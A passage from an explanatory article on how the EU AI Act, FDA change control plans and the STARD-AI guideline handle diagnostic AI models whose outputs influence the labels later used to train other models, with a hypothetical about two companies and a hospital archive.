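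The clause may apply to fewer devices than this suggests. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system on the market before the date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities are treated differently. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* adds that the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where the device rules already protect people at least as well as the Act does, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited. It isn't yet clear whether Article 15(4) will be among those limited.

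In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. For retraining, the method should cover how the manufacturer will collect new data, establish the reference standard and keep test data separate from training data. A manufacturer could use the plan to require readings made without AI assistance. Retraining after release is reported for few authorised AI devices, as Bilionis and colleagues note, so there is little experience of how such plans work.

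STARD-AI is a 2025 guideline, not a law, for reporting studies of diagnostic AI. It extends STARD, an older checklist under which researchers describe the reference standard, explain why they chose it, and report whether the people applying it knew the result of the test under study. The last item would reveal one form of the feedback loop, in which experts see a model's output before they provide the diagnoses used to evaluate that model.

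### When one company's model shapes another's data

Suppose company A sells a hospital a model that flags suspicious moles. Three years later, company B trains its own model on the hospital's archive. Neither model learns after its release.

On its most natural reading, Article 15(4) covers neither company, because it applies only to systems that continue to learn. It is less clear whether the article would cover company A if A retrained its model in the laboratory and released it as a new version.

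Article 10 of the AI Act comes closer. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine where their training data came from, how people labelled it and whether it contains harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. This would apply to company B even though the outputs were A's. But B can examine only what the hospital kept. Article 26 requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, so the hospital could delete them long before a developer arrives three years later. The logs also don't have to include the pathologist's first reading.

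| Rule | Company A retrains on its own model's influence | Company B trains on A's influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Covered if the model keeps learning in use | Probably not covered |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Covered | Covered, but the evidence may be gone |
| FDA change control plan | Covered if A's plan includes retraining | Doesn't govern B's first model |
| STARD-AI | Asks whether assessors saw A's output when A's model is under study | The same item asks only about B's output |

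A change control plan covers later changes to a device, so B's first model would go through the FDA's ordinary review. B could accurately describe its reference standard as a qualified pathologist's diagnosis without knowing that she had seen A's flag. B could also truthfully state in a STARD-AI report that the pathologist hadn't seen its model's output.

The regulatory gap is wider for cancer registries. Software that only sorts or codes reports may not count as a medical device, so the device rules may not apply to it, even though its output determines which labels later developers receive.

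A hospital could solve part of the problem by requiring company A, in its contract, to supply its model's output and version for every case. The hospital would store both for as long as it keeps the slide. Company A might object, because a competitor with thousands of its scores could train a model to imitate them. To prevent this, the hospital could give company B only the unaided readings and a note of which cases involved AI, and keep A's scores for its own checks.
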